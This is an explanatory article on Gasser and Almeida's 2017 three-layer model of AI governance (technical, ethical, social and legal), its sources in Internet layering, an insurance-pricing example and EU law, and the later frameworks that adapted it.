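# Gasser and Almeida's Layered Model for AI Governance

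## The problem the 2017 article addressed and the idea of layering

AI governance covers all the norms, institutions and practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, from technical standards to laws. *A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017), a five-page article in the November 2017 issue of the magazine IEEE Internet Computing, sorts these into three layers: technical at the bottom, ethical in the middle, and social and legal on top. Gasser and Almeida offer the model as a "helpful heuristic" for seeing how principles, norms and laws might work together, and they do not claim to have tested it.

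Urs Gasser, a law scholar, was then executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and co-led its initiative on the ethics and governance of AI. Virgilio Almeida, a professor of computer science at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, was a faculty associate at the same center. Almeida had practised Internet governance as well as studied it. He chaired the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee and, in 2014, NETmundial, an international conference in São Paulo on the future of Internet governance, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's profile *Virgilio Almeida*. The article reflects that background, as Gasser and Almeida propose to take inspiration from the structures that grew up around the Internet.

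### AI policy in 2017

Governments had only recently taken an interest in AI when Gasser and Almeida's article appeared in 2017. Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, found no hearings on artificial intelligence in the US Congress before 2016, when two took place within months of each other. The Obama White House held several workshops and published three reports that same year, and Japan and the European Union had proposed or formed official commissions on robots and AI. The 2017 article sketches a structure for rules that mostly did not yet exist, and Gasser and Almeida concede that regulating ahead of time is difficult in any industry. By the time Gasser (2024) wrote *Governing AI With Intelligence*, legislators in the United States and Europe had introduced hundreds of bills, and the EU had approved its AI Act.

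What the debate did produce was lists. Gasser and Almeida remark that people tend to present the challenges of a new digital technology as a catalogue of substantive issues, and they take their example from Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, whose roadmap for AI policy had been circulating in draft since August 2017. In their paraphrase it has five headings:

- Justice and equality: how far can designers make AI systems reflect fairness, accountability and transparency, and avoid new biases?
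- Use of force: how much human control do decisions to use force require, for instance with autonomous weapons, and who bears responsibility for the results?
- Safety and certification: how should society set safety thresholds and check them, particularly for machines that act in the physical world?
- Privacy: what new threats come from systems that run on data, whether governments or companies operate them?
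- Displacement of labour and taxation: which jobs will machines replace or transform, and what happens to public finances if robots pay no taxes?

In the published version, Calo calls his views "idiosyncratic" and acknowledges that other experts would choose different topics for the inventory. Boing Boing's *bots vs jerbs* (2017), which covered the draft, praised it as a well-ordered list of questions and noted that Calo did not offer answers. Gasser and Almeida add that one could easily add topics to the inventory, such as intellectual property or liability, and supplement it with themes that run across all the headings, such as explainability and inclusion.

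A list of this sort identifies what needs deciding, but not who should decide or with which governance instrument, meaning a single means of steering AI such as a standard, a set of principles, an audit requirement or a statute. It also hides connections between issues. A self-driving car raises questions of safety, privacy and employment, and a rule written for one will affect the others. Gasser and Almeida cite a related warning from Oxford researchers that lawmakers who write separate rules for algorithms, AI and robots may treat legal and ethical problems as unrelated even though the systems combine all three.

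### Three structural challenges

Gasser and Almeida therefore turn from particular issues to difficulties a regulator would face on any issue. They name three and use them to derive design requirements for any future model of governance.

One problem is information asymmetry. Only a few experts understand the techniques, and the systems are often inscrutable, so developers know far more than the consumers and policymakers whom the systems affect. The article therefore calls for governance to include mechanisms for improving "our collective understanding" of AI in its different forms and settings. Gasser had made a similar point that June in *AI and the Law*, writing that information asymmetries and a high degree of uncertainty make legal responses hard to design and "require learning systems". He suggested accountability models that draw on real-time data as a starting point.

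The term covers two problems that call for different remedies. Where developers know something that regulators do not, a duty to disclose can fix this. But some things are unknown to everyone, so they require research rather than disclosure. Calo points out that deep learning, the technique behind much of the period's progress, may establish a correlation without revealing a causal mechanism, so the people who built a system can predict an outcome but not explain it.

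The next challenge the article describes is reaching normative consensus, or agreement on what AI should and should not do. The debate in 2017 focused on risks, and Gasser and Almeida object that AI also promises large benefits, for example in pursuing the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets on poverty, health and the environment. They want a governance model to create opportunities for the parties concerned to weigh benefits against drawbacks and build agreement, especially where the design of a system involves a tradeoff. In a good example from Calo, researchers have measured how making a system more transparent or less biased can lower its overall accuracy. Engineers can quantify that loss, but it is hard to see why they alone should decide whether to accept it.

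Agreement will not be worldwide, so the article also requires a model to handle differences between places and contexts and to provide for interoperability among frameworks. Interoperability is an engineering term for the ability of different systems to work together without becoming identical. In governance, it might mean, for example, that a regulator in one country accepts an audit that a developer has already passed in another.

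Even if everybody understood the technology and agreed on what they wanted from it, there would still be a mismatch between the available tools of governance and the problem. Gasser and Almeida argue that effective, efficient and legitimate means are hard to design when the whole field is uncertain and complex, and that broader changes in the digital age limit what traditional law- and policymaking can do. This is the least developed part of the article. It cites a study of the "post-regulatory state" but does not specify those changes, and it attaches no separate design requirement to the mismatch. The requirement has to come from the conclusion they draw from all three challenges, that governance should combine several kinds of instrument and several kinds of actor.

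Gasser and Almeida write that the challenges point away from "simple state-centric, command-and-control regulatory schemes", in which a government lays down a rule and punishes those who break it. The article does not argue this step at length, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. To write a good rule, a legislature needs to know what the systems do, which information asymmetry prevents. It also needs agreement on what the rule should require, and there is no consensus. Finally, the rule has to remain suitable for a technology that changes quickly and crosses borders.

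Gasser and Almeida look for alternatives in the Internet, nanotechnology and gene drives (genetic modifications that spread through wild populations), where more complex forms of governance had emerged. They name four models without explaining any of them. The best known is polycentric governance, in which governments, firms, professional bodies, civic groups and other decision-makers each make rules within their own sphere and adjust to one another, with no single authority over them all. The state still has a role, and Gasser and Almeida insist that any new model must fit into existing law, particularly human rights.

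Calo had misgivings about the word "governance" and chose to write of AI "policy" instead. He thought that talk of governance resists official policy by "tacitly devolving responsibility to industry from the state", and that the handful of companies that dominate AI will naturally prefer ethical standards to binding rules. His worry partly applies to Gasser and Almeida's article, which makes handling AI's problems a shared responsibility among all relevant actors and does not say who must step in when one of them does nothing. But the top layer of their model includes legislation, and they argue against relying on state command alone, which is a weaker and more defensible position than the one that troubles Calo.

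### Modularity

When many actors use many instruments, the overall system has to be kept intelligible. Gasser and Almeida find that the models they surveyed share a way of doing this called modularity, which means dividing a complex system into parts with many dependencies inside each part and few between parts. Their account closely follows the wording of Yoo's *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy*, a 2013 law-review article on the engineering principles behind the Internet.

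Dividing a project into modules can reduce the number of dependencies people have to track. If any of a project's twelve tasks might affect any other, anyone who changes one task must check the effect on eleven others. The number of possible pairwise dependencies among n tasks is n(n − 1)/2, so twelve tasks have 12 × 11 / 2 = 66. If the tasks are sorted into three modules of four, each module has 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs inside it, which makes 18 in all. If each module deals with each of the others only through an interface, a fixed point of exchange whose form both sides know, the three modules need 3 such connections, and the total falls from 66 to 21. With twenty-four tasks in six modules of four, it falls from 276 to 51.

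Yoo (2016), in *Modularity Theory and Internet Regulation*, retells a story from the software engineer Frederick Brooks that shows how badly a project can go without such a division. When IBM was designing its System/360 computers, managers insisted that every programmer keep a workbook documenting all the other parts of the system. After six months the workbook was more than five feet thick, and there were 150 pages of updates a day.

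Of the original 66 pairs, 48 linked tasks that are now in different modules, and three interfaces have replaced them. This works only if most of the 48 dependencies were weak or nonexistent, or if what matters about them can pass through the interfaces. The economist Herbert Simon, whose analysis of complex systems is Yoo's starting point, accordingly wrote of systems that are only nearly decomposable, meaning that the links between their parts are weak but not negligible. Designers should draw the boundaries where dependencies are weakest, but they seldom know in advance where that is. If they guess wrong, strong dependencies end up between modules, where nobody is looking for them.

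Modularity also relies on hiding information, which fits a little awkwardly with the article's purpose. Engineers put into an interface only what other modules need and hide the rest, so that each team can treat the other teams' modules as black boxes. This reduces the communication needed between teams, but Gasser and Almeida open their article by complaining that AI systems are black boxes. The two uses of the phrase are compatible only if the interfaces carry the information outsiders need to judge a system. Otherwise, a modular scheme for governing AI could leave the original information asymmetry in place.

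### From computer networks to cyberspace

Layering is a form of modularity in which the parts are stacked, each resting on the one below. The article discusses two examples only briefly, though they differ in ways that matter for the model.

The International Organization for Standardization developed the Open System Interconnection (OSI) reference model in the late 1970s. The model divides communication between computers into seven layers, from the physical signal at the bottom to the application at the top. Yoo explains that each layer in such a network provides a service to the layer directly above it and uses the services of the layer directly below. A layer may exchange data only with its immediate neighbours.

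Yoo illustrates the mechanism with office mail. An employee puts a memo into an interoffice envelope with a colleague's name on it. The mail room puts that envelope, unopened, into a larger one with a postal address, and the postal service puts the larger envelope into a shipping container with a bar code. At the other end, people unpack the three in reverse order. Each handler reads only the outermost label and doesn't need to know what is inside, so the postal service could switch from trucks to trains without changing how the office writes memos. Layering similarly lets engineers change one layer while ignoring most of what happens in the others, as long as the interface stays the same.

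Gasser and Almeida, again following Yoo, define layering as an arrangement into "parallel hierarchies". The mail example helps explain this phrase. A network has one hierarchy at the sender's end and another at the receiver's, and each layer communicates with its counterpart, as the two mail rooms do in the example, and the two colleagues. The governance model has a single stack, so that part of the definition does not obviously apply to it.

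David Clark, the article's other source, was chief protocol architect of the ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, during the 1980s. His *Characterizing Cyberspace* (2010) describes four layers that cover much more than OSI's. The top layer is people, who communicate, make decisions and change cyberspace by how they use it. Clark notes that Wikipedia would not exist without its contributors. The second layer is information, such as business records, videos and web pages. The third is the logical building blocks, the services and standards that programmers use to make further services, for example by combining a database with the Web to generate pages on demand. The bottom layer is the physical foundations, which are computers, cables, sensors and radio links. Because these have a physical location, they fall under some government's jurisdiction, and the firms that own them have long been the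 easiest for regulators to find.

In a strictly layered system, the upper layers depend on the lower ones and do not influence them. Clark warns that this relationship is "much less precise" in his own scheme, since people both use and create information. He still finds the division useful for making sure that an analysis leaves nothing out. Attackers can destroy equipment, compromise software, corrupt data or corrupt people, so anyone defending cyberspace has to consider all four layers.

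Clark's model resembles the governance model more closely than OSI does. It includes people as well as machinery, it allows influence in both directions, and the sentence in which Gasser and Almeida introduce their own layers closely echoes his. But both OSI and Clark's model divide into layers the technology that somebody might want to govern. Gasser and Almeida's layers are meant to hold the instruments of governance, with technical standards at the bottom and legislation at the top.

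## What each layer contains and how the layers connect

Gasser and Almeida give each layer a single paragraph. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the contents as data governance, algorithm accountability and standards in the technical layer; criteria and principles in the ethical layer; and norms, regulation and legislation in the social and legal layer. Most of the detail is in Gasser and Almeida's examples, nearly all of which come from other people's work.

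### The technical layer

It makes more sense to read the technical layer, the bottom layer of Gasser and Almeida's model, as the instruments that act directly on data and algorithms than as the data and algorithms themselves. Gasser and Almeida place the whole stack between society and AI applications, and they fill the bottom layer with principles for handling data and algorithms. However, they also describe the layer as the foundation of AI governance, "the algorithms and data out of which it is built". Taken literally, this description puts the things to be governed inside the model, much as Clark's layers of cyberspace do.

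Data governance, in their usage, covers how AI algorithms collect, use and manage data. It should promote fairness and guard against discrimination by race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, gender, sexual orientation, disability or family status. For algorithms they adopt five principles, which Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, define roughly as follows:

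- Responsibility: people whom a decision harms have a visible way to seek redress, and one person inside the organisation has the job of putting things right promptly.
- Explainability: developers can explain decisions, and the data behind them, to users and other affected people in non-technical terms.
- Accuracy: developers identify, log and describe the sources of error and uncertainty, so that they can prepare for the worst case as well as the expected one.
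- Auditability: outsiders can probe and review how the algorithm behaves, with the help of documentation, technical access and terms of use that permit it.
- Fairness: decisions do not have discriminatory or unjust effects when one compares demographic groups.

The "accuracy" principle only requires developers to know and disclose where errors come from. It sets no minimum level of accuracy, so the name is slightly misleading.

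The principles grew out of a July 2016 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Gasser and Almeida cite the seminar's proceedings, Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues (2016), *Data, Responsibly*. The proceedings list seven principles, including two that Gasser and Almeida leave out, privacy and the ethics of experimenting on people. Diakopoulos and colleagues had dropped both from their version because others had covered them well, but they urged developers to consider them anyway. Gasser and Almeida adopted the shorter list without that advice. As a result, none of their three layer descriptions mentions privacy by name, although it was one of Calo's five headings.

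The drafters also proposed that developers put the principles into practice by writing a social impact statement. Developers would write it at the design stage, revisit it before and after launch, and publish it when the system goes live. It would answer questions such as who is responsible if the product harms users and how errors might affect different groups. The suggested steps include checking a random sample of the data by hand and publishing the error rate, and planning how to retire the system once nobody is actively developing it. All of this is voluntary and relies on developers to report candidly on themselves.

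### The ethical layer and the social and legal layer

Above the technical layer, Gasser and Almeida place high-level ethical concerns that apply to every type of AI system. People can use the criteria and principles in this layer to judge what an algorithm does. Gasser and Almeida name two sources for them: human rights, and the general principles for AI and autonomous systems drawn up by IEEE, the engineers' professional association that published the article. They do not list the IEEE principles or suggest what to do when two principles conflict.

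The social and legal layer concerns creating institutions and allocating responsibility for regulating AI. Gasser and Almeida give the example of an agency that the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed in 2016. As they describe it, the agency could define AI, exempt research in certain environments from strict liability, and set up a process for certifying AI systems.

Each of these powers addresses a practical difficulty. Gasser and Almeida note that AI had no universally accepted definition, so one written into a statute might cover the wrong systems a few years later. An agency could revise the definition more easily. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm even if it was not at fault, which might deter researchers from useful but risky experiments. Certification would have someone other than the developer examine a system. Social norms also belong to this layer, but the article gives no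 example of one.

### How the layers connect

Gasser and Almeida describe the three layers as interacting but explain the interaction only briefly. They write that the technical foundations support the two layers above, and that principles and criteria from the technical and ethical layers, together with existing national and international law, can be a starting point for specific legal norms. For example, before Scherer's agency could certify anything, it would need tests, which technical standards could supply, and a view of what counts as an acceptable result, which ethical principles could supply.

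Instruments can work together "within and across layers". For example, a company's social impact statement might draw on both a technical standard and a list of human rights. Gasser and Almeida do not specify what should pass from one layer to the next, although modular designs depend on such interfaces.

Gasser and Almeida suggest that near-term proposals could concentrate on standards and principles for algorithms, while nation-states work on legislation for mature AI applications in the medium and long term. They say only that the instruments can develop at different times, so the sequence is not fixed. They add that some layers would come into play only where an application poses substantial and concrete risks.

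The European Union followed a different order. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives the delay in preparing those standards as one reason why compliance proved more burdensome than expected. This supports part of Gasser and Almeida's suggestion, because a law that relies on technical standards is hard to apply before they exist. It is weaker evidence that the legislature should have waited, since standards bodies were writing these standards because of the Act.

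The article closes by suggesting that, as no international legal framework specific to AI existed, a global oversight body could act as the "curator of global principles and emerging norms". It might be a multistakeholder committee with seats for governments, companies, academics and civil society, a form Almeida knew from Internet governance. As a curator, it would collect and maintain norms but not enforce them. The article doesn't discuss who would appoint the committee or why governments would listen to it.

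### The insurance example

Gasser and Almeida illustrate the ethical layer with an AI application that analyses an insurance company's data and charges a group of people higher premiums because of variables such as gender or age. They conclude that the application violates the principle of equal or fair treatment. They do not consider the example at the other two layers, and doing so makes their conclusion seem hasty.

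In the technical layer, the task is to find which variables affect the price. Diakopoulos and colleagues recommend that developers let outsiders query a system and observe its responses. An auditor could then submit pairs of imaginary applicants who differ only in sex and compare the quotes. Equal quotes would show that the system doesn't use sex directly, but it might still use variables that correlate with sex.

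A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose that a car insurer covers equal numbers of men and women, and that the average yearly cost of claims is €560 for a man and €440 for a woman. There are at least three ways to set the premiums:

| Pricing rule | Average man pays | Average woman pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each sex pays its own expected cost | €560 | €440 |
| Everyone pays the same | €500 | €500 |
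| Everyone pays €200 plus €0.03 per kilometre (men average 12,000 km, women 8,000 km) | €560 | €440 |

The first rule is actuarially fair, meaning each group pays what it is expected to cost the insurer. The second treats men and women equally, but the average woman pays €60 more than her claims cost. The third ignores sex and charges people who drive the same distance the same price, yet it produces the same averages as the first.

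An audit can establish every figure in the table but not which rule is fair. That question belongs to the ethical layer, and Gasser and Almeida answer it in favour of equal treatment without discussing the actuarial argument. Computer scientists had already described the difficulty at Dagstuhl, where Suresh Venkatasubramanian and two co-authors observed in a talk that the notions of fairness in different papers are internally consistent but seem mutually incompatible. Abiteboul and colleagues include the talk in the proceedings. Each notion depends on assumptions about how well the data reflect the unobservable qualities that matter for the decision.

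EU law has settled the matter for sex, but not for age. A 2004 directive forbids insurers to set different premiums or benefits for individuals because of their sex, but it let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' case summary, *CJEU*, two individuals and a consumer organisation, Test-Achats, challenged Belgium's use of this exception. On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's aim of equal treatment. This was a large change because every member state had allowed insurers to use sex to price life insurance.

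The ruling does not affect age or disability, which EU law did not then regulate as factors in insurance pricing, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011). Gasser and Almeida mention gender and age together, but an insurer in 2017 could lawfully use age but not gender. The directive also excludes occupational pensions, where a separate law allowed different benefits for men and women if actuarial calculations justified them.

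The Commission accepts variables that correlate with sex as long as they are "true risk factors in their own right". A charge per kilometre would probably pass this test, because people who drive more have more opportunities to crash. A charge for owning a brand of car that men happen to prefer would need more justification.

The AI Act classifies AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, which brings duties on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The classification does not forbid any pricing variable or cover car insurance. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Insurers' systems already in use by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Until that date, the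 ban on pricing by sex, which predates the AI Act by two decades, constrains a life insurer's algorithm more than the high-risk rules do.

The law can also help with the audit. Testing an insurer's prices for bias by ethnic origin requires data on ethnic origin, which EU data protection law places under special protection. The EU now allows more companies to process such data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and under safeguards. Here the social and legal layer supports the technical one, the reverse of the direction Gasser and Almeida spell out.

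### Values that appear in more than one layer

Fairness appears twice in the technical layer, as an aim of data governance and as one of the five principles for algorithms, and again in the ethical layer, as the principle the insurer violates. Human rights are both a source of ethical principles and part of the existing law on which the top layer builds. The model therefore fails if its layers are meant to put each value in only one place.

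The layers are better read as sorting the forms a value can take. Mäntymäki and colleagues interpret them similarly, as different kinds of requirements that follow different logics. Fairness can be a comparison of error rates between groups, a criterion for judging the result, or a duty that a court will enforce. In the insurance example, these are three separate tasks, suited to an auditor, a public debate and a legislature respectively.

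Responsibility is divided between the layers in a similar way. In an essay reposted by the Living Library, the principles' drafters explain that by "responsibility" they mean that somebody has the authority to deal with harmful effects in good time, not legal responsibility. A company could satisfy the technical principle by appointing such a person without settling who pays compensation, which is a question for the top layer.

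The technical layer still depends on the ethical one, even though the ethical layer sits on top of it in the model. The fairness principle rules out "discriminatory or unjust impacts", and engineers can't test for an unjust impact without first deciding what would be unjust. Diakopoulos and colleagues say they deliberately left some terms under-specified so that the principles would apply broadly, and they advise developers to talk to people who know the social setting where the system will operate.

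### The right to explanation

Gasser and Almeida's main example of existing regulation is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which was due to apply from May 2018. They write that it offers a "(limited) 'right to explanation'", under which companies will have to disclose an algorithm's purpose and the kind of data it uses to make automated decisions. For this they cite an article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi whose title says that a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist in the GDPR.

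The contradiction is partly a matter of wording. A company could tell everyone in advance what an algorithm is for and what kinds of data it uses, since these are facts about the system in general. Explaining why the system turned down a particular person is different. One can believe that the GDPR requires the general information but not the individual reasons, and the word "limited" suggests that Gasser and Almeida had something like this in mind. Even so, "right to explanation" was a confusing name for a right to general information, given the paper they were citing.

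The Court of Justice took up the question in a case about a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused the customer because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another Austrian court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do.

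On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. One suitable way is to say how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that the customer would have passed the credit assessment with a higher income. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

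This goes well beyond what Gasser and Almeida described in 2017. The explanation must cover the person's own data and help them challenge the decision. This requirement is also close to the explainability principle in Gasser and Almeida's technical layer, which calls for explanations in non-technical terms, so a voluntary principle for developers now has a counterpart in binding law. The Court based its judgment on the text of the GDPR, not on that principle. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, finds the source of the right in the article that gives people access to information about how their data is processed.

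If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A member state cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This reduces the information asymmetry between companies and both regulators and customers. The judgment lets a rejected applicant learn how a company used their data, but it does not give researchers the access they need to check whether the system treats thousands of applicants fairly. The auditability principle recommends that kind of access.

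## How later frameworks used and changed the layers

Writers have cited the 2017 article both in passing and to discuss its model, sometimes in the same paper. Early in their paper, Mäntymäki and colleagues list it with three other works that note the importance of AI governance. A few pages later, they summarise its three layers and explain why they prefer different ones. A citation index counts their paper once, just as it counts a paper that only mentions the article in passing, so citation totals are a poor measure of how many people have used the model.

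In Gasser and Almeida's model, the layers consist of governance instruments. Later writers who used the model mostly kept the word "layer" but applied it to other things. One survey has confused the model with a successor.

### Layers as parts of policymaking

Wirtz, Weyerer and Sturm (2020) wrote *The Dark Sides of Artificial Intelligence* for public administrators. They thought governments were lagging behind AI's development and that the literature offered few answers on how regulation could prevent harm. Their framework is meant to guide officials through the regulatory process.

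Sigfrids and colleagues write in *How Should Public Administrations Foster the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) that the framework combines arguments from Gasser and Almeida with others from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan, whose "society-in-the-loop" proposal treats control over algorithms as a kind of social contract. Gasser and Almeida had already cited Rahwan when they argued that governments, companies, academics and civil society should all take part in governing AI.

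Sigfrids and colleagues present the 2017 and 2020 models as one five-layer scheme. The last column below applies each layer to a car insurer's pricing program.

| Layer | What belongs in it | Insurance example |
|---|---|---|
| AI technology and services | The kinds of AI and the settings where people use them | A program that sets premiums |
| AI challenges | Social, ethical and regulatory effects and risks | One sex pays more than the other |
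| Regulation | The challenges and responsibilities that regulation should address | Whether insurers must answer for variables that correlate with sex |
| Public policy | Laws, social norms, ethical codes, standards and certificates | A ban on pricing by sex, or a standard for auditors |
| Collaboration | Balancing conflicting interests and building trust | Insurers, customers and regulators discuss which variables are acceptable |

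All three of Gasser and Almeida's layers fit into the fourth row. For the other rows, the five-layer scheme makes layers out of topics that the 2017 article discusses outside its model. Technology is what the three layers are supposed to govern, the challenges resemble the list taken from Calo, and agreement among stakeholders is one of the design requirements.

This makes the scheme more complete as a checklist but weaker as a stack, because a risk is the reason for having a law, not something that supports it as a technical standard can. The five layers work better as questions for an official: what the technology is, what might go wrong, what regulation should cover, which instruments to use, and whose agreement is needed.

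Wirtz also tried sorting the field by subject. *Governance of artificial intelligence* (Wirtz and Kehl, 2022) puts risks and guidelines under the same six headings, from technology and data to ethics and law. An official who identifies an economic risk, for example, can look for guidelines under the economic heading.

### What the Finnish review found

Sigfrids and colleagues, at the VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland, reviewed research on how public administrations could encourage the ethical development and use of AI. They searched academic databases three times between October 2019 and April 2021, found 2,240 papers after removing duplicates, and narrowed these to 21. The 21 include Gasser and Almeida's 2017 article and the paper by Wirtz and colleagues.

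Sigfrids and colleagues concluded that the comprehensive frameworks in this group were "all theoretical", because nobody had tested them empirically or developed them systematically with the people they would affect. They therefore treat the frameworks as tentative suggestions, much as Gasser and Almeida had presented their own. But the review covers peer-reviewed work up to April 2021 and leaves out policy papers and studies of governance inside organisations, so it would not have included a trial within a company.

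The review also describes an alternative to layers, proposed by Patricia Gomes Rêgo de Almeida (not the Almeida of the 2017 article) and two co-authors. Their framework assigns tasks such as auditing, certification and legislation to particular public institutions, which fills a gap in the 2017 model, since that model gives little detail on who should do what. Sigfrids and colleagues object that the framework is rather top-down and gives citizens almost no role. Their own proposal, which also has no layers, is that AI governance should be comprehensive, inclusive, institutionalised and actionable.

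### How three layers became five

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on the problems that AI2050, a philanthropic programme, wants solved by 2050. Its discussion of governance mistakenly credits "Gasser and Almeida" with five layers: technical, responsibility, regulation, public policy and collaborative. Their 2017 article has three layers, none of which is about responsibility or collaboration as such. The reference given for the five layers, number 589, is to the 2020 paper by Wirtz and colleagues, and the bibliography doesn't include the 2017 article.

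Leech and colleagues most likely took the list from the Finnish review by Sigfrids and colleagues, kept the correct reference and wrote down the wrong names. Under public policy, both papers call for attention to the "various contexts and levels of implementation in the technical layer", and the rest of the two entries is nearly identical. Leech and colleagues also cite the review shortly before the list, on another point. The review introduces its five layers with a sentence that names both the 2020 and the 2017 models, so a reader could easily attribute the list to the wrong authors.

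Besides affecting credit, the error would lead anyone relying on the survey to expect the 2017 model to cover hardware more directly than it does. Leech and colleagues give "compute governance", the tracking and control of high-end chips, as a leading example of a policy that spans the layers. The example fits a scheme whose first layer is AI technology in general, but Gasser and Almeida describe their technical layer in terms of data and algorithms, without mentioning chips. A law restricting chip sales would belong mainly to their social and legal layer.

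### The hourglass model

Mäntymäki and colleagues, at the University of Turku in Finland, made a more deliberate change. They wanted to help organisations that develop or use AI turn ethical principles into daily practice, so they needed to know where in an organisation this work would happen.

Mäntymäki and colleagues compare three existing ways to define a layer. Gasser and Almeida divide layers by kind of requirement. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman divides them by who can act on a system, distinguishing teams, organisations and whole industries. Brendel and co-authors follow the management distinction between strategic, tactical and operational decisions. Mäntymäki and colleagues call all three valid but choose another, in which AI systems sit inside organisations, which sit inside an environment. One organisation may run many systems, and one environment may contain many organisations.

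The environmental layer, at the top, contains outside demands on an organisation. Mäntymäki and colleagues rank these roughly from most to least binding: hard law, principles and guidelines, and pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors. The layer therefore combines law and ethics, which Gasser and Almeida put in separate layers. This is reasonable from a company's point of view, because both are requirements it did not write.

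The organisational layer has no counterpart in the 2017 model. Managers have two main tasks in this layer. The first is to decide what the organisation wants to use AI for and provide the staff, training and processes to do it. The second is to state which values the organisation will follow and how much legal and reputational risk it will accept. The second task matters because principles conflict. For example, a company may have to give up some efficiency to respect privacy, and without guidance from management each development team would make that choice itself.

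At the bottom is the AI system layer, where designers and developers carry out the decisions. It has eight components:

- the AI system as a whole
- its algorithms
- data operations
- risks and impacts
- transparency, explainability and contestability
- accountability and ownership
- development and operations
- compliance

Mäntymäki and colleagues divide their framework's components into 67 numbered tasks and place these along a system's life cycle, from design through verification and deployment to operation and monitoring. Six of the components need attention throughout. Accountability and the organisation of development work need it mostly at the design stage, when someone has to appoint an owner for the system and for each algorithm.

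The name "hourglass" refers to the way requirements flow down. Laws and principles enter at the wide top, pass through the organisation at the narrow neck, and spread out into practices for individual systems. The image is only approximate. Some legal duties, such as documentation requirements, apply to AI systems directly, so Mäntymäki and colleagues add an arrow that bypasses the neck. Information also travels upwards, because managers need reports from each system to keep an overview of them all.

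The ban on pricing insurance by sex can illustrate the two directions. The rule reaches an insurer from the environment, and management decides how cautious to be about permitted variables that correlate with sex. Developers then check the data for those variables, test the system for discrimination and monitor its effects after launch, all of which are on the task list. If they find a growing gap between men's and women's premiums, the system's owner reports it and management can reconsider its decision. Gasser and Almeida do not describe a route like this one.

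The upward flow in the hourglass model becomes less useful to outsiders once it leaves the organisation. Mäntymäki and colleagues call the flow from organisation to environment "communication and engagement", through which a company can try to influence its stakeholders and the rules it faces. That could include honest disclosure, but it could equally be lobbying. The hourglass mainly closes the information gap between developers and their own managers, whereas Gasser and Almeida's 2017 article started from the gap between developers and everyone else.

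The model's definition of success has a related weakness. Nearly all the components, including transparency, aim to align something with "the organization's strategic goals and values", so a firm that places little value on transparency could meet that aim by explaining very little. Mäntymäki and colleagues partly address this, since they assume that organisations obey the law and want them to adopt ethical norms from their environment. But beyond what the law requires, the result still depends on what managers choose to value.

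Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the model with industry partners and tested it with a large Finnish financial company, which takes it further than the frameworks reviewed by Sigfrids and colleagues. But Mäntymäki and colleagues do not describe how the test worked, what the company changed or how they judged the outcome. The test is evidence that practitioners could work with the model, but it does not show that their AI systems became fairer or safer. The researchers also checked each element of the model against the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, so a company using these elements today would have to check them again against the final, amended law.

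### From law to certificate

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, cite the 2017 article as an example of a layered approach. They find such models useful for organising the subject but complain that it remains unclear how the layers interact and how anyone can assess compliance across them. Their remedy is to make each layer a more specific version of the one before:

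1. Governments and international organisations make laws, regulations and policies.
2. Standards organisations turn these into detailed requirements.
3. Standards organisations also define procedures for testing whether a system meets the requirements.
4. Researchers and industry supply the tools and metrics for the tests.
5. Developers and auditors take part in a certification system that confirms compliance.

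Agarwal and Nene reverse part of the 2017 arrangement by calling law the foundation, a term Gasser and Almeida use for the technical layer. Their framework also makes clear what passes between layers. For example, a law might require fairness, and the next layer would turn that requirement into a standard.

The separate ethical layer has disappeared, and its principles are now part of law and standards. This is awkward for a value like fairness, because no audit can decide which of an insurer's possible pricing rules is the fair one. If the legislature only asks for "fairness", the standards organisation has to choose, and it may treat the choice as a technical matter.

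Agarwal and Nene apply the framework to two cases chosen for contrast. AI fairness has attracted much research and regulation, while AI incident reporting has no legal mandate, common categories or certification in most countries. They go through the layers one at a time to identify what is missing in each case. They call this validation, but it tests only whether the framework helps people find gaps, not whether filling those gaps in the order of the layers improves compliance.

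The boundaries between the layers are also less sharp than the list implies, because one instrument can combine the functions of several layers. Agarwal and Nene, for example, cite the same Indian document on rating AI fairness as both a standard and an assessment procedure, and note that it covers certification too.

### Gasser's later approach

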